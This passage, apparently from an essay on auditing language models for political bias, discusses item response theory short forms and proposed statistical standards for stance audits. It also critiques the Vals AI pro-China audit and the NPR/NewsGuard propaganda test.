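information = discrimination² × probability × (1 − probability)

For a model at the question's position, a discrimination of 2 gives information of 4 × 0.25 = 1, and a discrimination of 0.5 gives 0.06, so one question of the first kind is as informative as 16 of the second. For a model two units away, the high-discrimination question gives only 0.07, because the auditor could have guessed the answer. A good short form therefore needs high-discrimination questions at several positions.

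*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tries two ways of shortening a set of 5,255 questions. One is a fixed short test, and the other is an adaptive test, in which the software updates its estimate of the model after each answer and then asks the question that would be most informative. Adaptive tests are efficient, but they give different models different questions. An auditor therefore can't compare two models question by question, and the comparison depends on the fitted curves being right.

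*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) fits such curves to 105 political items in two stages. The first estimates how likely a model is to decline to answer, and the second how strongly it agrees or disagrees when it does answer. A stance audit needs this separation because a question that some models refuse and others answer could otherwise seem to distinguish their stances well.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), the fitted positions reproduced the ranking of models on every safety benchmark, with correlations between 0.97 and 1.00. They also separated 67 models that had all scored above 95% on one benchmark. This is good evidence that the curves fit those models, but it doesn't establish that a few questions chosen from the curves would place a new model correctly.

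A short form can also distort the models' averages, because its questions tend to be ones on which they differ. If it covered only the three topics that best separate the American and Chinese models (Taiwan, Xinjiang and the South China Sea), the gap between the two groups would be 1.25 instead of 0.87, and the American average would be +0.38 instead of +0.12.

Questions that separated older models may also fail to separate newer ones. Anand tried 71 questions on five models and kept the 38 that separated them most. Across a wide range of old and new models, differences between models made up 16.6% of the variance in scores on the selected questions. Among ten current frontier models, the share was 1.9%. On another test set, Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%, so greater similarity among current models may not be the only reason for the larger drop.

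*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 newly released models using data from before each release and a few of the new model's own scores. The typical error was 9.20 points with one such score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Part of that drop is automatic, because the study counts each revealed score as an error of zero. Even so, a few scores from the new model helped more than data on additional older models.

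An auditor should therefore choose a short form using one group of models and test it on models released later. The later models also answer the full list, so the auditor can check whether the short form reproduces their full-list averages and ranking better than random sets of the same length do. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* makes the same comparison on held-out models. A short form that passes is useful for spotting changes between full audits, but the auditor should repeat the test with each new generation of models.

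### Proposed standards

The standards below are proposals, not established rules. They ask more of an audit as its conclusion becomes more ambitious.

| Conclusion | What to ask | How to calculate the interval | Wording the result permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a fixed list | Every question on the list, in several wordings and with its reverse | From wordings and repeats within each question | "Model A took the American side on five of these seven propositions" |
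| Direction of one model's lean | A random draw from a published list of disputes, covering every issue | From the average for each question, or for each topic if questions share topics | "Model A leans towards the United States on disputes of this kind" |
| Comparison of two models | The same questions and wordings, scored by the same judges | From the difference on each question or topic | "Model A leans further towards the United States than model B" |
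| Profile by issue | A separate draw for each issue | Within each issue, widened for the number of issues | "Model A favours the United States on Taiwan, and its stance on trade is unclear" |
| Rate of repeating falsehoods | A random draw from a list of false claims, mixed with true ones | From the rate for each claim | "Model A repeated between 10% and 30% of false claims of this kind" |

For a profile of seven issues, the widened intervals have 99.3% coverage, which in large samples means multiplying the standard error by about 2.7 instead of 2. The chance that at least one of the seven intervals misses its true value is then at most 5%.

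An auditor should pair every proposition with its reverse. If the budget doesn't allow both versions, reversing a random half of the questions still cancels out, on average, any tendency the model has to agree.

One response per prompt is enough for an average over many questions, as long as the auditor repeats a random tenth of the prompts to measure chance variation. A claim about a single question needs many more responses to that question.

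**Double-coding.** Two people should separately score about 100 free-text answers from each group of models the audit compares. Models used to score answers should come from more than one developer, and none should score answers from its own developer's models.

**Unit of analysis.** The interval has to be calculated from questions or topics, because pooling responses treats them as independent when they aren't. Guey and colleagues tested whether the gap between American and Chinese models differs by topic. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if none really existed) was about 10⁻¹⁴⁶ when they used every response and 0.02 when they used one number per model. They rely on the second figure and call the first inflated.

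The auditor should also choose the unit of analysis before seeing the results. For Google's Gemini, which averaged −0.28, Guey and colleagues got a p-value of 0.12 with 28 averages and 0.04 after combining each proposition with its reverse. Using the seven topic averages gives about 0.06. The researchers report both of their figures and treat Gemini's lean as exploratory, but a less careful auditor could have published only the 0.04.

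An average near zero should rarely be described as "neutral". GPT-5.3 averaged +0.03, but its topic scores ran from −1.25 on tariffs and the dollar to +1.01 on Xinjiang. Treating the topics as a sample gives an interval for the average from −0.82 to +0.87. An accurate report would state that the audit doesn't show which way GPT-5.3 leans overall, then give the topic scores.

The auditor should publish the exact wording of every question, the model versions, dates and settings, the raw answers, and each coder's scores. The raw answers matter because nobody can question a model again once the company has withdrawn it. Guey and colleagues print their propositions in both languages and offer an online tool that runs the same kind of test on other models.

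Publishing questions makes them less useful for the next audit, because companies can correct those answers. After NPR showed Microsoft the queries on which its search summaries had failed, those queries stopped producing summaries, and Google said some of its responses had changed too. An auditor can hold back a random half of the list for the next round and publish it afterwards.

**Updates.** After a model update, the auditor should ask the same questions again and have the same judges score the old and new answers together. *Model Audit* is a good example of repeating a study on newer models because it states where it departs from the original. The original method sent refusals to the judge, where they usually lost to substantive answers. The new version excludes any question that a model refused in either language. This choice matters for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused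 22.5% and 23.8% of the questions. Anyone with the project's code can reverse it by changing one setting.

*Cross-Model Audit*, from the same project, offers a way to add new models to an existing scale. Judges compare each of nine models with two others on 828 questions, separately in English and Chinese, and also compare each model's answers in the two languages. A statistical fit turns the wins and losses into scores on one scale. An auditor who has kept the old answers could add a new model by comparing it with two old ones.

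### What published studies disclose

Many published studies would fail even the basic requirements. Anand ran five searches that returned 628 papers, sampled 320 and had a language model code 312 of them. Of these, 227 used judge models to compare AI systems.

| What the paper states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Which judge model it used | 91% |
| Number of questions | 70% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 46% |
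| Exact version of the judge | 39% |
| Whether it repeated the evaluation | 20% |
| Control for the order in which the judge saw answers | 16% |

One person coded 30 of the papers without seeing the automated results. That person found that 17% reported whether they had repeated the evaluation, and disagreed with the software on only one paper. The 20% figure for repeats is probably too high, because it includes papers that ran a judge twice only to reverse the order of the answers. The person and the software agreed less on whether papers reported uncertainty, and estimates of that share ranged from 46% to 67%, depending on the coding.

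These papers mostly measure the quality of answers, so audits of political stance may disclose more or less than they do. Only 146 of the 227 papers named both the judge and the number of questions. An outsider needs at least those two details to estimate the smallest difference a study could detect. Anand could make an exact comparison for 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench. All were smaller than 0.54 points on a five-point scale, the smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect with that benchmark's 80 questions. The improvements may still be real, but the tests were not precise enough to show that they are.

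### Vals AI on pro-China lean

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, published its audit, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), on 12 October 2026. The company asked models from China, the United States and elsewhere hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. The models answered in free text, in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian and Spanish. Scores run from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most), and mixed answers always score 0.

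The audit supports the claim that a model's stance varies with the language of the question. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Answers also differed slightly between Simplified Chinese, used on the mainland, and Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Translation error is a less likely cause of this smaller difference, since the two forms of Chinese differ mainly in script.

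The audit also shows that some Chinese models criticise their government. GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and described the violations as extensively documented. One such answer is enough to refute the claim that Chinese models never criticise their government. Because "yes" is the critical answer to that question, a test of GLM's stance should also include a question where "no" is the critical answer, such as whether China respects human rights.

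Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official Chinese positions, describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with government authority on a question of principle. A model that favours strong government everywhere would meet the last condition without any preference for China. Asking the same questions about other governments would distinguish a preference for China from a preference for strong government. The score also doesn't measure support for the United States, so it can't show that a model prefers China to the United States.

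The number of questions is probably not the main weakness. With 300 independent questions and a standard deviation of 0.7 in the scores, the margin of error would be about ±0.08. If the 300 questions covered only 30 issues, with a correlation of 0.5 between questions on the same issue, it would be about ±0.19. Even that wider margin would be small enough to distinguish a strongly pro-China model from a strongly critical one, but too large to rank models with similar scores.

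Ozerov handles refusals unusually well by letting readers choose whether a refusal scores 0, scores +1 or is excluded, and see how the results change. Most recent Chinese models rarely refuse, so this choice matters mainly for DeepSeek's latest model, which refuses often.

The results also changed, sometimes substantially, when Ozerov forced yes-or-no answers, and models then reasoned more about which response was expected. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents typically reduced their pro-China lean, as did telling a model it was working for a US company. A fair summary is that, in free-text answers to sensitive questions about China, Chinese models were more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. How they answer other kinds of questions or behave inside a particular company's product remains open.

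### NPR and NewsGuard on foreign propaganda

In the NPR and NewsGuard test, published on 30 August 2026, six chatbots with web access answered two questions about each of 15 false narratives in mid-July, and about three quarters of the 180 responses debunked the narrative. If the responses were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would be 68% to 81%. If responses about the same narrative have a correlation of 0.5, the 180 responses give about as much information as 28 independent ones, and the interval is 57% to 87%. If the 15 narratives are typical of recent ones of this kind, the test therefore supports saying that the chatbots debunk them most of the time, but "three quarters" is only a rough estimate.

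NPR also reports that University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack found similar failure rates when auditing some of the same models with similar claims. A second audit with comparable results is better evidence than a narrower interval from the first.

The test is too small to rank the chatbots. Each gave 30 responses about the same 15 narratives. With the same correlation, a chatbot that debunked the narrative 75% of the time would have an interval from 53% to 89%. The finding that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed than when it succeeded rests on even fewer responses, because it concerns only the failures of one chatbot.

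NPR found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. For this comparison, a chatbot failed only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Both rules are lenient, since a chatbot could pass with a correction in its sixth paragraph, and a search engine could pass with one accurate link near the bottom of the page. The test doesn't measure which a reader is more likely to notice. The comparison between summaries is even weaker, because Google's appeared for all but three of the 30 queries and Bing's for fewer than half.

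All 15 narratives were false, so a chatbot that denied every surprising event would do well. NPR's rules partly guard against this, because a response counted as a debunk only if it also analysed the claim or its sources accurately. Including some true but surprising events would guard against it better. The narratives also came only from China, Iran and Russia or their allies, so the test gives little evidence of which country a chatbot favours.

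The questions were in English, but NPR cites evidence that models are more favourable to China's government in Chinese. In its methodology, NPR does not mention repeating questions or using a second coder, an omission that matters for answers that fall between a debunk and a failure. The test covers only a chatbot's first answer, but Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves the response.

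### Whether small groups can afford the standards

Journalists and small groups might object that such standards would leave auditing to universities and large companies. That would be a loss, because newsrooms often test the products people actually use, and do so while a false story is still spreading.

This objection is weak when it rests on the cost of asking more questions, at least for models that a program can query. *attempting to quantify chinese bias in open source llms*, a LessWrong post, describes one person's audit with 250 questions, two non-Chinese models for comparison and a freely available judge model. The software developer Willison has released smevals, a standalone tool that runs a small set of questions on several models and grades the answers.

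Chatbots on websites take more work to test because someone may have to enter the questions by hand, as NewsGuard did. Suppose an auditor wants to ask six chatbots 40 questions, with two phrasings of each and a reverse of both. That makes 960 responses, or 32 hours of work at two minutes each. Choosing one of the four versions at random for each question cuts this to 240 responses and eight hours. The auditor still covers all 40 questions, and mainly loses the ability to measure how much the wording matters.

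NPR could have narrowed its interval without collecting more responses by asking one question about each of 30 narratives instead of two about each of 15. At the same correlation, the 180 responses would have been equivalent to about 51 independent ones instead of 28, and the interval would have been 62% to 85%. But NewsGuard would have had to write 15 more fact-checks, which take far longer than typing a question into a chatbot. NPR also could not have compared a neutral and a leading question about the same narrative.

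The objection applies most strongly to human work. Scoring 100 answers at two minutes each takes a coder more than three hours, and an audit in several languages needs coders who can judge tone in each of them. A small newsroom may not have two people who read Mandarin, but it could share coders with another organisation or limit its claim to English.

The easiest way to meet the standards is usually to narrow the claim. A reporter who finds that a chatbot invented a massacre can publish that answer, with the question, the date and the model version, without a confidence interval. The reporter needs a sample only to say how often the chatbot does this, or which country it favours.
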